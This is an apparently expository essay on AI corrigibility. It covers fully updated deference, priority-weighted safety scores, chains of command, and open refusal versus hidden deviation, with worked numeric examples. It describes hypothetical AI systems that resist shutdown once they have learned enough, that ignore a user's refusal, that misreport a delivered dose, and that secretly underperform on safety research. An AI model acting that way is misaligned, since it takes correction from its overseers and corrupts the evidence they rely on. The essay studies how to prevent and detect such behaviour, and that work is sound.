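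Partial remedies can backfire by making the assistant ask for approval less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user knows only whether her version number begins with 1 or 2, and the assistant's best policy is to ask before running any code. If she learns the full version number, the average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best policy is now to run one kind of code without asking. Letting the assistant send slightly longer messages can also make it ask less. A dosing program should therefore show the doctor the readings behind its recommendation of 40 units when it asks for her approval, but this gets harder as the program draws on more data than she can read.

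### When there is nothing left to learn

An AI system that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument. Suppose an AI system would let people switch it off because they know something about its proper aims that it doesn't. It could instead avoid being switched off, learn whatever it can by observing people, and then act on what it has learned. After that it would have no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their model, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

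In Russell's example, asking a user who errs 10% of the time is worth 15.4. If the assistant could learn her tastes perfectly from years of her messages, deciding without her would be worth 18. She would lose nothing if it had learned the right thing. The danger is that an assistant could learn everything its model allows and still be wrong, like the one with no concept of step-free access. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour, so answering its questions about colour would not make it safer.

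Permanent uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. If an action is equally likely to be worth −10 or 50, and no evidence could settle which, the system will treat it as worth the average, 20. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently advanced system with uncertain aims will resist correction just as much as one whose aims are already fixed where the first system's would eventually settle.

Defenders of Russell's approach reply that the problem is the system's starting beliefs. If the system gave some probability to what people actually want, and reasoned well from the evidence, it would resist being switched off only when that was a mistake by people's own standards. That is true, but deference then no longer offers its main benefit, which was to protect people when the designers had got those beliefs wrong.

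The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts Arbital's argument as a good one about the long run, but he thinks uncertainty doesn't solve the basic difficulty of learning values, which he describes in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. To do better than the person it learns from, a system has to separate her mistakes from her preferences, and more data on her behaviour won't do that without a good model of how she errs. He also doubts that uncertainty addresses the worst dangers, since uncertainty about whether people minded is unlikely to be the reason an AI system would kill everyone.

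Christiano still sees some grounds for optimism. The point at which a system has nothing left to learn may be far off. He says Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that the best available model of human values is always good enough, which he finds mostly plausible for a brief period. He also thinks a system might learn the narrower aim of remaining open to correction well enough that fully updated deference would not be a big problem. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he thinks this could happen through training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown.

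Another reply is that people care about being obeyed as well as about results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent which cares about respecting human preferences would not be indifferent between following an order and evading it. Suppose the user in Neth's example minds being bypassed, which lowers the value of booking without asking from 40 to 35. Asking is then better as long as she errs less than about 13% of the time, compared with 1.2% before. This gives a confident assistant more reason to ask, but only if it has learned how much she minds.

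Arbital's argument is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty as a permanent guarantee, but a much weaker objection to relying on it for now, with assistants that still have a lot to learn about their users.

### Deference as a prior constraint

Designers can instead make deference a requirement that the assistant's other aims can't outweigh. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) scores an assistant separately on five things, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

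Suppose the hotel's value to the user lies between −60 and 60, and the five weights are 270, 150, 140, 130 and 1. Asking scores 1 for deference and acting without asking scores −1, so asking gains 2 × 270 = 540. Acting could gain at most 2 × 140 = 280 on truthfulness, 130 on avoiding irreversible effects and 2 × 60 = 120 on the task, or 530 in total. The assistant therefore asks, however confident it is and however often the user errs. It also asks in Garber and colleagues' example, where an assistant that cared only about the result would sometimes act without asking.

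Nayebi proves that an assistant can satisfy all the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average, and that one which violates them can do good. To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the user is vigilant, meaning she says no whenever she expects the action to be worse than stopping, and that stopping is not itself harmful. An insulin pump may not meet the second assumption, because stopping it can harm a patient who needs insulin.

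The two approaches fail in different circumstances.

| | Deference from uncertainty | Deference ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The user errs and the assistant is right | The assistant can act on the better answer | The assistant accepts her mistake |
| The assistant is confident and wrong about what she wants | It may ignore her refusal | It accepts her refusal |
| What designers must get right | Its starting beliefs about people's preferences | Its measure of deference, and whose orders count |
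| Demands on people's time | It asks when the answer could change its decision | It asks before every action the rule covers |

In Neth's example, if the user errs 10% of the time, asking is worth 36.4 and booking is worth 40, so an assistant that must ask gives up 3.6 on average. But suppose the assistant has overlooked something important to her, such as step-free access, and the hotel is really worth −30. Booking it then loses 30, while asking loses only 3 on average, because she mistakenly approves it 10% of the time. Requiring the assistant to ask is worthwhile if the chance of such an omission is above 3.6/(3.6 + 27), or about 12%. The designers have to judge that chance, because the assistant's own beliefs don't account for the omission. The case for requiring it to ask is stronger if a mistake would be irreversible, and weaker if a wrong booking can be cancelled for free.

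A constraint also has to hold after training. A real system would learn its five scores from data, and Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation rises in proportion to its errors in learning and planning. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary system that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. People also have limited time for oversight, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the separate problem of when to use it.

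Designers can combine the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both uncertainty and "non-Archimedean" utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of a more important one. An assistant could be required to accept any refusal and use its uncertainty to decide which actions are worth proposing.

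### Developers' published rules

A rule that puts deference first has to specify whose orders count. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch. The dosing program also needs a rule for whose order to follow if the doctor enters 50, a nurse enters 45 and the patient asks for less.

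AI developers address this in published rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI describes the core of the framework as a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. The framework also includes a promise that OpenAI will never use system messages (standing instructions that the user doesn't write) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

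Milli and colleagues' model and Nayebi's scores both assume that only one person gives orders. A chain of command covers cases where several people do. For the insulin pump, it could give the doctor's order of 50 priority over the nurse's 45. That alone doesn't settle whether the pump should treat the doctor's order as evidence of what she wants or as a limit on what it may do. The commitments about the company's conduct matter because a model that reliably follows orders will also follow bad ones from whoever ranks highest.

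Published rules have no mathematical guarantee like the one Nayebi proves for his weights. A developer can write that control comes first, but training determines how a model behaves when a rule and a task conflict.

### Open refusal and hidden deviation

An AI system can depart from its instructions openly or in secret. Suppose researchers ask a model to help test a safety method, but training has left the model inclined to avoid that kind of work. It could refuse and explain why, or accept the task and do it badly without telling the researchers.

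A model that openly refuses a task leaves people in control, because they know it hasn't done the work and can explain the purpose of the task, change it or do it themselves. If the model instead does the work badly without telling them, it has decided for them that the work won't be done properly.

When a system secretly deviates from an instruction, it also corrupts the evidence that people use for their next decision. In the earlier example, 40 units left the patient's glucose at 180, and 50 would have brought it to his target of 140. Suppose the pump displays 50 but delivers 40. His glucose is 180 again, and the doctor concludes that 50 is too little. She enters 60, and if the pump delivers the full dose this time, his glucose falls to 100. If the program had openly refused to give 50, she could have given the dose by hand and learned its real effect. A model's poor work can mislead researchers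 in the same way if it convinces them that a promising safety method has failed.

Nayebi makes the same distinction by scoring deference and truthfulness separately. An assistant that switches itself off without asking loses as much for deference as one that acts without asking. It loses nothing more unless it also deceives people about what it has done, in which case it loses its truthfulness score too. To leave room for conscientious refusal, a developer would also have to lower the penalty for openly declining a task, so that a model with doubts has no reason to hide them.

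Hidden underperformance is hard to detect from results alone. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hard tasks when it does its best and 10% when it holds back. It fails most of them either way, so one failure is very weak evidence that it held back. A developer could instead compare matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The developer would need roughly 200 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10%, assuming the results are independent.
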